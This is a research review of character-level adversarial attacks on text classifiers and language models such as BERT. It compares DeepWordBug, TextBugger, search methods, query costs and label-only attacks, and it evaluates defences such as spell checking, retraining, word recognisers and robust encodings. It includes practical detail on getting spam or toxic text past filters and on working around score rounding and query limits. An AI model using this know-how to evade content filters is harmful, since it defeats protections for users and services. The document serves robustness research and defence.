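The distance between word vectors is even less informative for typos. GloVe probably has no vector for "terrib1e", and Li and colleagues gave missing words random vectors in their models. If they did the same when measuring distance, a typo's distance doesn't reflect how easily people can read it.

Newer measures have similar problems. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered scientific papers to raise the scores that AI reviewers gave them. They compared the altered sentences with the originals using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. DeepWordBug changed only 0.9% of the characters and scored 0.982. BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest replacement words, changed 13.6% and scored 0.983, even though in the paper's example it turned "implicit relation discovery" into "explicit relation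 discovery", a different research topic. BERTScore rated the two attacks as almost equally faithful, so it can't be tracking what a reader would understand.

### A rerun in which TextBugger changed far more words

Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021), in *ReinforceBug*, argue that TextBugger's success rates are too high because many of its texts would be no use to an attacker. They ran it on four neural networks of their own:

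| Texts | Success rate | Words changed | Links changed | Average sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 43.1% | 46.6% | 35.2% | 0.62 |
| Tweets, some of them spam | 66.0% | 24.7% | 97.7% | 0.59 |
| Yelp reviews | 44.9% | 21.9% | 6.3% | 0.67 |
| Toxic comments | 42.1% | 24.8% | 45.1% | 0.61 |

In the 2018 tests on long film reviews, TextBugger changed at most 9% of the words. The paper's prose exaggerates the contrast by giving the average share of words TextBugger changed as more than 59%, although its own four results average about 30%. The prose also gives 9% as the share of links changed in Enron emails, but that figure is for TextFooler.

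The similarity scores suggest that Sabir and colleagues' rerun differed from the attack that Li and colleagues ran. TextBugger is supposed to stop when the similarity falls to 0.8 or below, yet the averages here are all between 0.59 and 0.67. Sabir and colleagues used the same sentence encoder, so most of these texts would have counted as failures under the original threshold. The rerun shows what TextBugger does without that threshold, so it is weak evidence of how much the 2018 version changed the texts.

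The point about links is stronger, and none of the three questions about readability covers it. A person can read a web address with one wrong letter, but clicking on it won't lead to the spammer's site. TextBugger's published steps don't exempt links from changes. In tweets, which average 15 words, a link may be one of the strongest signs of spam, which would explain why the attack altered nearly all of them. A spammer who left the links alone would probably succeed less often than the 66% in the table.

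Sabir and colleagues built such a rule into their attack, which also leaves names and email addresses alone in some of the datasets. It changed none of the links and 3% to 11% of the words. Its success rate was only 15% on tweets and 31% to 39% on the other texts. The attack also limits spelling and grammar errors and searches for changes in a different way, so these rates don't show how much protecting links by itself lowers the success rate. The evidence for the quality of its texts comes entirely from automatic measures.

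### Stricter questions for human judges

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* sets out four tests that an altered text may have to pass. It should keep its meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original in its characters, and not look altered. According to the paper, misspelling attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger, can be expected to pass all but the grammar test if readers can correct the misspellings, though a text with many misspellings may look suspicious.

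The paper also proposes better questions for human judges. Asking how "similar" two texts are inflates the scores, because people may call sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. The paper proposes showing judges both versions and asking how strongly they agree, from 1 to 5, that the changes preserve the meaning. An attack passes if the average is at least 4. To test whether the changes are noticeable, researchers should mix altered and real texts and ask judges which are which. If judges can't notice the changes, they will be right half the time.

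The researchers asked judges these questions about texts from two attacks that replace words with synonyms. TextFooler averaged 3.28 for meaning and the other attack 2.70, both well below the pass mark. Judges could tell TextFooler's texts from real ones 69% of the time. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's limits until judges agreed that the meaning had survived, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They didn't ask judges either question about misspelled texts. DeepWordBug and TextBugger may not show the same drop, because a reader can correct "terrib1e" but can't recover a word that the attack has replaced.

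How much it matters if people notice the changes depends on who reads the text. The paper gives the example of people who download an illegal copy of a document. They know that someone has altered it but don't care as long as they can read it. Similarly, a misspelled insult still works if its target notices the odd spelling.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied a stricter check. It used 14 methods, including TextBugger for typos, to alter texts from a standard set of language tests. Five people judged each altered text, which passed only if at least four of them chose the original label. About 90% of the texts failed.

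This seems to contradict TextBugger's 94.9%, and the stricter pass mark can't explain the difference. If each judge independently gave the right label 95% of the time, about 98% of texts would get at least four correct votes out of five. The other attacks and the harder tasks are more likely reasons. Many of the texts were used to test whether one sentence follows from another, which can depend on a single word. Wang and colleagues also kept only texts that fooled several models. If a change alters the meaning, every good model should change its answer, so this filter may have selected more of the texts that human judges would reject.

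The 90% failure rate is for all the attacks together, not TextBugger alone. Typos account for 933 of the 2,546 examples with altered words in the finished benchmark, more than any other kind of word change. They may have passed the human check more often than synonyms did, or the researchers may have started with more typos.

An attacker who wants readable misspellings could also collect ones that people already use. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) presents ANTHRO, an attack that takes its misspellings from text people have written online. In the paper's experiments and human studies, ANTHRO gave the best trade-off between fooling the classifier, keeping the meaning and avoiding notice. This makes sense because people who disguise a word usually want others to understand it, while picking letters at random doesn't take readability into account.

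### Typos in a long paper

Lin and colleagues tested whether graduate students who knew the field would notice an attack. In the first test, the students saw two papers, one of them altered, and had to say which one was altered or that they couldn't tell. In the second, they saw a single altered paper, learned which kind of attack to look for, and had to find the paragraph that contained the change.

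| Attack | Kind of change | Couldn't tell which paper | Chose the right paper, of those who chose | Found the right paragraph, of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Misspelled words | 55% | 62% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | Punctuation marks inside words | 41% | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | Words suggested by a language model | 72% | 50% | 8% |

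The accuracy figures must leave out people who couldn't tell, because for DeepWordBug the 55% who couldn't tell and the 62% accuracy add up to more than 100%. The paper mentions 31 participants, but all the percentages in the table fit 29. If there were 29, 16 couldn't tell which paper DeepWordBug had altered, eight chose correctly and five chose wrongly, which is hardly better than guessing. In the second test, 24 of the 25 who chose a paragraph found the right one and four couldn't say, so 83% of the whole group succeeded.

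The same kind of typo was therefore hard to notice in one test and easy to find in the other, partly because the students had less to compare in the second test. They also knew to look for misspellings, which a real reviewer wouldn't. A reviewer who found one would probably put it down to carelessness. The result also applies to a few typos in a very long text, so it is weak evidence about a news item with typos in most of its words, or a one-line comment whose only insult contains a zero.

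Replacement words were much harder to find, even for students who were looking for them, which agrees with the TextBugger study. Readers can spot a misspelled word by itself, but they need to know what the authors meant to notice "explicit" in place of "implicit".

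## The 2020 search benchmark: what ranking words costs and what it gains

Many papers since 2020 that report results for "DeepWordBug" or "TextBugger" ran the versions in the TextAttack library rather than the original attacks. The library rebuilds both attacks from interchangeable parts, so researchers can replace the part that chooses which words to change and leave the rest alone. A group that included TextAttack's developers did this to measure how much ranking the words helps.

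### Both attacks rebuilt from shared parts

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divide every attack into four parts. A goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, a transformation proposes changes, constraints rule some of them out, and a search method decides which words to change and which changes to keep. The paper describes 16 published attacks in these terms. The current code for the two attacks looks like this:

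| Part | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Changes tried on each word | Swap, substitute, delete or insert a letter | Insert a space, delete a letter, swap letters, use a lookalike, or use one of five replacement words |
| Constraints | Total edit distance of 30 | Sentence similarity of 0.8 |
| Search | Rank every word with the unknown token | Rank every word by deleting it |

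Both versions leave very common words alone and change each word at most once.

The original DeepWordBug makes one random typo per word, but TextAttack's version queries the classifier with four typos, one of each kind, and keeps the most damaging. It stops as soon as the label changes. For a text of n words, it makes up to 1 + n + 4c queries, where c is the number of words it tries to change.

Against a recurrent network trained on AG's News, the rebuilt attack succeeded on 83.4% of texts and changed 19.4% of the words, or about eight in an average text. Morris and colleagues list a success rate of 72.5% for the original, which could misspell up to 30 words. The two attacks were tested on different networks, but the result fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that most of the original's typos were unnecessary. The rebuilt attack needs about 74 queries per text if it tries only the words it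 ends up changing, while the original needs 42.

TextAttack's TextBugger, which skips the sentence ranking, has also changed over time, so results from different releases may not match. The 2020 version took its replacement words from vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues had adjusted to push opposites apart, so "expensive" should turn into "cheaper" less often than in the original attack. That version also ranked words by replacing each one with the unknown token instead of deleting it.

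Descriptions of the attack also vary. Morris and colleagues' summary table lists only character changes for TextBugger, although their code also replaces words. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) describes it as an attack that replaces words with similar ones and doesn't mention misspellings. Comparing two "TextBugger" results therefore requires checking which changes each program made.

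### Ranking against random order

A new attack often combines a new search method with new rules about which changes are allowed. If it succeeds more often than earlier attacks, the reason may be looser rules rather than a better search. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Searching for a Search Method* by fixing the rules and varying only the search method.

The benchmark's attacks replaced words with synonyms from three sources: neighbours among the adjusted GloVe vectors, and two databases of word meanings, HowNet and WordNet. A replacement had to be the same part of speech, and the altered text had to stay at least 0.9 similar to the original on an automatic measure. GloVe replacements also had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original word. The targets were a recurrent network and BERT, a language model pretrained by Google on a large body of text. The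 texts were 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 short film reviews and, for BERT only, 1,000 sentence pairs where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

The ranked searches order the words once, then work down the list, trying every permitted synonym for each word and keeping the best. "Random order" does the same but takes the words in random order. Full greedy search tries every synonym at every position, keeps the single best change and starts again on the altered text. Beam search works the same way but carries forward the eight best texts instead of one. The table shows the results for BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack.

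| Search | GloVe success | Queries | HowNet success | Queries | WordNet success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Ranked by gradient (white-box) | 33.2% | 55 | 77.6% | 189 | 53.7% | 94 |
| Ranked by unknown token | 33.2% | 187 | 92.3% | 344 | 55.3% | 232 |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Full greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
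| Beam search, eight texts | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 67.3% | 9,674 |

Compared with random order, ranking words by unknown token tripled the number of queries and gained 3.3 points when the attack used GloVe synonyms. It gained 20 points with HowNet synonyms, using only 23% more queries. Ranking beat random order in all 15 combinations of model, texts and synonyms, so the advantage is real, but it never exceeded 3.3 points outside HowNet.

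Replacing a word with the unknown token, as DeepWordBug's Replace-1 does, worked about as well as deleting it, as TextBugger's word score does. Both methods did at least as well as gradients in 12 of the 15 combinations. This supports Gao and colleagues' result that an attacker with only confidence scores can rank words about as well as one with gradients, at least when the gradient ranking uses only the gradient's size.

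Greedy and beam search succeed more often than ranked searches, but their number of queries grows with the square of the text's length rather than in proportion to it. This matters less on short texts. Against BERT on short film reviews, with HowNet synonyms, greedy search raised the success rate from 53.6% to 78.6% and the number of queries from 58 to 214. An attacker with one short message to get through might well accept the extra queries.

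### When ranking is worth its queries

Ranking uses up queries before the attacker changes any words, so random order was ahead at the smallest query budgets in the benchmark. An attacker with 50 queries can't finish ranking a 130-word review. At larger budgets, ranking words by deleting each one or replacing it with an unknown token overtook random order.

Whether ranking saves queries also depends on how many typos the attack tries per word. Suppose a single word decides the label of a 41-word text. An attack in random order reaches that word after 21 words on average. With one typo per word, random order takes 21 queries and ranking first takes 42. With four typos per word, random order takes 84 queries and ranking first takes 45. Random order does better on real texts than in this example, because several words can usually help to change the label.

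The weak result with GloVe was largely due to a shortage of permitted replacements. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found that an average of 0.72 neighbours per word passed the benchmark's word-similarity limit. Most words had no permitted replacement, so there was little to search. They reran the test on BERT and short film reviews, with and without the limits. They also added a much cruder attack that goes through the text repeatedly, picking both the word and its replacement at random and keeping the change if it helps.

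| Search | Success with limits | Queries | Success without limits | Queries | Words changed without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by unknown token | 17.8% | 30 | 99.6% | 154 | 17% |
| Random order, best replacement | 16.8% | 13 | 99.6% | 173 | 20% |
| Random word, random replacement | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 38% |

Without limits, the crude attack fooled BERT almost every time with a tenth of the queries, but changed more than twice as many words. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's constraints are too strict and its tasks too easy to compare search methods meaningfully. However, their texts were short, which favours random choice. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that this kind of random sampling fails on long IMDB reviews.

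Misspelling resembles the case without limits, since almost any word can take a typo. If the same pattern holds, ranking helps keep the text readable more than it helps the attack succeed. On Yelp reviews that every search method in the benchmark attacked successfully, swapping in HowNet synonyms changed 4.7% of the words when they were ranked by unknown token, compared with 7.5% in random order. But Yoo and colleagues didn't test typos, so this is only an analogy.

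### Query counts with character edits

Fewer measured query counts are available for misspelling attacks. Goodman's, Shen's and Becker's groups all found that DeepWordBug takes roughly 90 to 140 queries on short texts. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which tests attacks on misinformation classifiers, lists DeepWordBug among the methods that need fewer queries, often with little loss in performance. Good attacks took from just under 60 to just over 100 queries on its two tasks with short texts, and many more on the two with long texts.

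Ghosh and Rusert, whose BinarySelect method removes halves of a text instead of single words, also tested an attack using lookalike characters. The target was a network that processes film-review sentences character by character, so ranking took about one query per character. With at most five characters changed, ranking every character took an average of 108 queries and cut accuracy from 85.8% to 47.8%, while BinarySelect took 31 queries and cut it to 56.0%. Without a limit on changes, the two methods needed almost the same number of queries, 135 and 133.

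### Testing half the text at a time

BinarySelect saves queries by remembering the scores of the pieces it has already removed. Suppose a classifier labels "This long film was a truly awful mess" negative. With invented numbers, the search goes like this:

| Piece removed | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| This long film was | 0.02 |
| a truly awful mess | 0.60 |
| a truly | 0.05 |
| awful mess | 0.50 |
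| awful | 0.40 |
| mess | 0.08 |

After six queries, the program picks "awful". If misspelling it isn't enough, the program picks "mess" next, which takes no more queries because its score is already known. It then goes back to "a truly" and splits it, which takes two more queries.

On IMDB reviews, finding ten words this way took 57 queries on average, compared with 231 for deleting every word in turn. On AG's News it took 36, only slightly fewer than the 40 for deleting every word. The method also misses some important words, because a half can look unimportant even though it contains a word the classifier relies on.

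The paper reports queries per attacked text, which overstates the benefit of a search that uses fewer queries if it also fails more often. Dividing by the success rate gives queries per fooled text, including queries from failed attacks. The table shows this figure for BERT, with up to 15 words replaced by synonyms.

| Texts | Queries per text, every word ranked | Queries per text, BinarySelect | Queries per fooled text, every word ranked | Queries per fooled text, BinarySelect |
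|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 222 | 150 | 422 | 318 |
| IMDB | 317 | 173 | 713 | 607 |
| AG's News | 125 | 127 | 336 | 359 |

On IMDB, the saving in queries is 45% per text but only 15% per fooled text. The averages from Yoo and colleagues leave out failed attacks, so they also understate how many queries an attacker would need.

Without a limit on changes, BinarySelect took 526 queries per IMDB review against DistilBERT, while ranking every word took 407. Ghosh and Rusert calculated that an attacker who knew in advance how many words had to be changed in each review, and chose between the two methods accordingly, could reduce this to 341. They tried to predict the better method from the classifier's initial confidence, but this saved no queries compared with always ranking every word.

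Belde and colleagues combined the two methods in a hybrid search. It splits the text into two, three or six pieces and keeps splitting the most important piece until it is shorter than 10% of the text, then deletes that piece's words one at a time. A "dynamic" version uses practice texts to find how many pieces work best for texts of different lengths.

With three pieces, the hybrid search cut the average number of queries per successful attack on DistilBERT from 425 to 392 on IMDB and from 153 to 138 on AG's News, but raised it from 329 to 346 on Yelp. The dynamic version alone needed more queries than ranking every word did on all three datasets. The paper's headline saving of 26%, for the sentence-based search on IMDB, is relative to BinarySelect, not to ranking every word.

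One of the larger reductions in queries is hard to explain. On film-review sentences averaging 20 words, the hybrid with two pieces took 38 queries and BinarySelect 54. Ten percent of 20 words is two words, so the hybrid would switch to single deletions only when there was almost nothing left to split, and the two searches should need nearly the same number of queries. Some other difference between the programs probably explains the gap.

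Lv and colleagues reduce queries later in the attack, when it tests replacements for the words it has found. Their method records how far each replacement lowered the classifier's confidence in earlier texts. When the same word comes up again, the method uses a statistical test to pick the replacements that have clearly done better than the rest, and tries only those. This cut queries by 32.6% on average.

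The same idea should work for misspellings. An attacker who has learned that "awfl" fools a service but "awfull" gets corrected doesn't need to test either again. Hosseini and colleagues similarly suggested collecting successful edits in a dictionary. Reusing results won't help someone who wants to get only one text past the filter.

*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports a larger average reduction in queries, 75%, but its comparison includes two attacks that use at least 20 and 50 times as many queries as its own. Its attack used at least 33% fewer queries than TextFooler, and its success rate was less than two points lower.

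### When the service returns only a label

Label-only attacks can't rank words by score, so they start by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes. They then restore as many of the original words as they can while keeping the label wrong.

LBA, a 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, starts this way and then keeps improving the altered text. It picks one of the changed words at random and proposes another synonym. Before using a query, it estimates how promising the new text is from its similarity to the original, its fluency and how often changes at that position have appeared in successful texts. It sends the classifier only the proposals that pass this test, which is partly random.

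Guo and colleagues compared it with TextBugger in attacks on BERT under fixed query budgets, and gave TextBugger access to confidence scores. All the label-only attacks share one success rate because they began with the same random replacements.

| Texts (average words) | Queries allowed | TextBugger success | Label-only success | Words changed, TextBugger | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
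| Short film reviews (20) | 50 | 32.6% | 90.7% | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| Short film reviews (20) | 150 | 63.3% | 94.6% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| AG's News (43) | 100 | 23.9% | 78.0% | 7.6% | 14.3% |
| AG's News (43) | 300 | 56.8% | 87.7% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Yelp (152) | 200 | 38.4% | 97.1% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| Yelp (152) | 600 | 76.4% | 99.6% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| IMDB (215) | 400 | 44.8% | 87.3% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| IMDB (215) | 1,000 | 76.1% | 93.3% | 7.7% | 3.7% |

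Surprisingly, attacks with less information succeed more often. One reason is that ranking uses around half of the smallest budget on most of these texts before TextBugger changes anything. Another is that TextBugger has to stay within its similarity threshold, while the label-only attacks can start by changing as many words as they like.

Some of the label-only successes also changed the meaning. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label LBA's texts from the smallest budget. The share of short film reviews given their original label fell from 91.5% before the attack to 66%, so perhaps a quarter of those texts no longer expressed the same opinion. The Yelp result is more convincing, because the share fell only from 98% to 95%. However, GPT-4o rated only 32% of the altered Yelp reviews and 16% of the news items as fully understood.

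Success rates are lower under stricter rules. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, gave seven label-only attacks up to 1,000 queries per text, but let them change no more than 10% of the words and required a similarity of at least 0.9. Against DistilBERT, the best of the seven succeeded on 32.5% of AG's News texts and 73.9% of Yelp reviews, and the weakest on about 10% and 13%. Different attacks tended to succeed on different texts, so Chen and colleagues ran three in sequence with a shared query limit, which raised the best results to 36.8% and 75.1%.

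These attacks use synonyms, but the same approach could work with typos. An attacker could misspell every word in a 41-word text and, if the label changes, correct the words one at a time, undoing any correction that brings the original label back. This takes 42 queries, the same as ranking the words with Replace-1. The attack fails if the fully misspelled text keeps its label, as spam is likely to when the filter treats unknown words as a sign of spam.

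### Hiding scores, rounding them and limiting calls

A service can block DeepWordBug and TextBugger in their original forms by returning only labels. An attacker can still switch to a label-only method, though the resulting text may be clumsier or the attack may succeed less often.

Rounding scores is a weaker form of hiding them, and neither Guo's nor Chen's group tested it. If a service rounds to one decimal place, a fall from 0.94 to 0.41 still shows, but 0.94 and 0.88 both become 0.9. An attacker could often still find the most important word in a short comment. In a long review, where removing any single word hardly changes the score, many words would look equally unimportant. The attacker could then remove larger pieces of text, as BinarySelect does, to produce bigger changes.

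Query limits work better against attacks that rank every word than against label-only attacks. Cutting the limit for a Yelp review from 600 queries to 200 halved TextBugger's success rate, but lowered the label-only attack's rate by less than three points. Stopping label-only attacks would require a much tighter limit, which would also affect ordinary customers. Since every query in these attacks is a slightly different copy of the same text, a service could look for that pattern instead. Guo and colleagues note that attackers who send many similar inputs are more likely to be exposed.

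Charging per call mostly deters people who want to alter many texts. The attack in the BinarySelect test needed 422 queries per fooled Yelp review. At a hypothetical price of $1 per 1,000 calls, that comes to 42 cents for one review and $4,220 for 10,000. Someone working at that scale would have good reason to train a copy of the classifier and attack the copy instead, since each transferred text needs only one query to the real service.

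## Spell checkers, word recognition and retraining as defences

Hiding scores and limiting queries make the attacks harder to run but leave the classifier just as easy to fool. A service can also correct spelling before it classifies a text, or train a classifier to handle typos. The DeepWordBug and TextBugger papers both include quick tests of these ideas, and later groups built defences specifically for misspellings.

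### Correcting the spelling first

Gao and colleagues ran texts altered by DeepWordBug through a free autocorrector before classifying them. Their recurrent network, which sorts news into four topics, classified 88.5% of the original texts correctly.

| Typo in each chosen word | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy with the autocorrector |
|---|---|---|
| One letter inserted | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Two letters swapped | 14.8% | 77.3% |
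| One letter substituted | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| One letter deleted | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Two letters substituted | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Two letters deleted | 14.3% | 33.7% |

An inserted letter is easy to repair because all the original letters are still there. Deletions remove information. For example, "court" without its "o" and "r" becomes "cut", a real word that an autocorrector has no reason to change. Random guessing among four topics gives 25% accuracy, so 34% means the autocorrector hardly helped. Readers might struggle with these texts too.

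Correcting the spelling can also remove a useful clue, since odd spellings are often a sign of spam. Gao and colleagues warn that a classifier can't distinguish a corrected message from a normal one.

Li and colleagues tried a spell checker from Microsoft Azure that takes the surrounding words into account. The table shows the success rates of both attacks, on IMDB reviews for the first four services and on Wikipedia comments for the others.

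| Service | TextBugger | After spell checking | DeepWordBug | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% | 20.8% | 68.1% | 9.8% |
| Azure | 100% | 32.2% | 56.3% | 15.9% |
| Google | 70.1% | 22.2% | 43.6% | 15.9% |
| Watson | 97.1% | 27.1% | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| IBM classifier | 61.8% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% | 79.3% | 35.1% |
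| Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% | 53.1% | 30.4% |

The spell checker fixed fewer than 10% of TextBugger's replacement words, most of which are spelled correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could use more of these replacements. They also conclude that TextBugger remains the stronger attack after spell checking, but most of its lead existed before the checker was applied. On Perspective, 59% of TextBugger's successes still worked after spell checking, compared with 49% of DeepWordBug's. On Google, 32% of TextBugger's and 36% of DeepWordBug's did.

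Both tests probably make spell checking look better than it is, because the attacks seem to have chosen their typos without a checker in place. If a service has a built-in checker, the attacker sees scores for the corrected text and can discard any typo that the checker repairs.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, attacked spell checker and classifier together. Their program tries each permitted typo in a film-review sentence until the label changes. A single typo cut a word-level network's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%. Adding the open-source spell checker After the Deadline in front of the network lowered this slightly further, to 55.8%. Without a checker, nearly all typos of a word become the same unknown token, but a checker may turn them into several different wrong words, which gives the attacker more to choose from.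 The checker did help BERT, raising its accuracy after one typo from 45.8% to 67.0%.

### Retraining on altered texts

Retraining means adding altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. Gao and colleagues retrained a network on 20,000 altered texts and their originals. Its accuracy on altered texts rose from about 12% to 62%, while its accuracy on ordinary texts fell slightly.

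Li and colleagues added 2,000 altered texts to the training data of each of their own models. Before retraining, the white-box version of TextBugger succeeded on 82% to 95% of texts. Afterwards, the models misclassified 11% to 28% of the altered texts, and their accuracy on ordinary texts changed little.

Neither group reports running the attack again on the retrained model, even though the altered texts exploit the old model's weaknesses. Suppose a classifier relies on "awful", and retraining on reviews containing "awfl" makes it rely on "boring" instead. It will now classify the old altered reviews correctly, but a new attack would rank "boring" first and misspell that. Retraining may also teach a model with a subword tokenizer what the fragments of "awfl" mean, but this may not help with "awfuul", which splits into different fragments.

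When Pruthi and colleagues reran their attack after retraining, most of the benefit of retraining disappeared. They repeatedly attacked BERT and trained it on the texts that fooled it, until it stopped improving. Its accuracy after one new typo was 47.0%, compared with 45.8% without the extra training. After two typos it was 20.2%, compared with 24.6% without the extra training. The retrained models had learned their training examples well but handled typos in new words poorly.

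A more intensive kind of retraining worked better. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues trained BERT against their own attack, Charmer, which searches for the most damaging character edits. With one edit allowed, Charmer's success rate on film-review sentences fell from 64% to 20%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered sentences also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%, but it classified about 69% of all sentences correctly after the attack, up from about 33%.

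This protection didn't extend to TextFooler, which replaces whole words and still succeeded 95% of the time. Training on replacement words didn't help against typos either. Charmer's success rate was 67%, and the difference from 64% is within the variation between training runs.

### Guessing the intended word

Pruthi and colleagues proposed putting a word-recognition model in front of the classifier. The recogniser reads the whole sentence and replaces each word with the one the writer probably meant. It is trained separately from the classifier, so it can protect several classifiers.

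The recogniser describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, ignoring their order, so "stupid" and "stuipd" have the same description. A missing letter, as in "stpid", changes the description only slightly, and the neighbouring words help identify the intended word. A recurrent network reads these descriptions in both directions and chooses a word for each position from a list of 10,000. The researchers trained it on film reviews that they had filled with random typos.

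Some words aren't on the list, and for these the recogniser returns "unknown". The researchers tried three fallbacks:

- **Pass-through:** leave the word as the writer typed it.
- **Background model:** ask a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of reviews with about 78,000 different words.
- **Neutral word:** replace the word with "a", which says nothing about the sentiment.

The table shows the results for BERT on film-review sentences. The attacker could swap, delete or insert letters, or substitute a neighbouring key.

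| Defence | Words recognised wrongly | Accuracy with no attack | After one typo | After two typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background model | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The background model made the fewest mistakes, but the neutral word gave slightly better protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity:

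sensitivity = number of different inputs that reach the classifier / number of typos tried

If an attacker tries 100 typos of "dreadful" and the recogniser passes 30 different results to BERT, its sensitivity is 30%. The attacker needs only one of those 30 to fool BERT. In tests, average sensitivity was 30% when the recogniser passed unknown words through unchanged, 15% when it fell back on a background model, and 11% when it replaced them with a neutral word. A recogniser that makes more errors can therefore be safer if those errors produce fewer distinct outputs.

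Using the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy on unattacked text from 89% to 84% in a test on 200 pairs of sentences, where BERT had to decide whether both sentences in a pair meant the same thing. This was partly because the neutral word replaced correctly spelled names.

### One code for a word and its likely typos

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea of limiting the attacker's options. Its defence gives a word and its likely typos the same code instead of trying to recover the intended word, and the classifier receives only the codes.

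To build the codes, the researchers take the 100,000 most common English words and list the typos an attacker could make in each. Some typos belong to more than one word. "Aut", for example, could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. If "at" and "aunt" had different codes, an attacker could use "aut" to switch from one code to the other, so the simplest solution is to group words that share a typo and give each group one code.

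These groups can grow very large, because "at" shares a typo with "abet", "abet" shares one with another word, and so on. The classifier then can't distinguish words that have little in common. An improved version starts with every word in its own group and merges two groups only if this improves a weighted score:

score = 0.3 × fidelity + 0.7 × stability

Fidelity is high when common words keep separate codes, and stability is high when the typos of each common word get few different codes. A typo shared by words in different groups gets the code of the most common of those words. Anything that isn't a listed word or typo gets a special code for unknown words.

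In the tests, an attacker could make one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million permitted versions. But most of them produce the same codes, so the researchers could check every coded version of nearly all texts and calculate the exact accuracy under the worst attack. For the other defences they ran a limited search, so a better attack might lower their accuracy further. The table gives averages over six language tasks.

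| System | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with the word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The encodings gave by far the best protection but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 10 points. If every attack were as strong as in this test, the encodings would improve overall accuracy only when attackers had altered more than about 13% of the texts. Few services are likely to be attacked that often, although a spam filter might be.

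### When the attacker ignores the rules

Both defences assume an attacker who follows certain rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five: never edit the same word twice, never change a word's first letter, never change its last letter, never edit words of fewer than four letters, and use only lowercase English letters, which rules out adding spaces. They ran Charmer on film-review sentences with up to ten edits, first under all five rules and then with one rule lifted at a time.

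| Rule lifted | Success against the word recogniser | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| Same word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| No short words | 74.6% | 0.96% |
| Last letter fixed | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| First letter fixed | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Lowercase letters only | 99.2% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The 0.96% shows that the encodings work extremely well against the typos they were built for, but they fail almost completely once the attacker can use other characters. "Terrib1e" isn't on the list of typos of "terrible", so it gets the code for unknown words. "Terri ble" splits into two strings that may not be on the list either. In both cases the classifier loses the word, as the word-level models of 2018 did.

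The original attacks routinely make these edits. TextBugger's most common changes on commercial services were inserted spaces and substituted characters, often lookalikes, and DeepWordBug can change any letter in a word. With all the rules lifted, Charmer needed an average of 1.3 edits to defeat the word recogniser, slightly fewer than the 1.5 it needed against undefended BERT.

Both Pruthi et al. and Jones et al. justify their rules by citing research on reading words with jumbled inner letters. Without the rules, an attacker could also change "not" to "now", which may alter the correct label. Abad Rocamora et al. reply that a sentence can keep its overall meaning even if one word becomes unreadable.

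The defenders' argument is reasonable for first letters and short words, but it doesn't account for the 98.09%. In that test the attacker still couldn't change short words or the first and last letters, and most readers can understand "terrib1e" or "terri ble".

Adding lookalike characters to each word's list of typos could extend the encodings, though more words would then share typos and might need the same code. Spaces are harder to handle because the defence codes each string between spaces separately.

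### Labels that provably can't change

The encodings come with a guarantee that covers only typos on the list. Other methods prove that a label will stay the same after edits of any kind, but only up to a small number of them.

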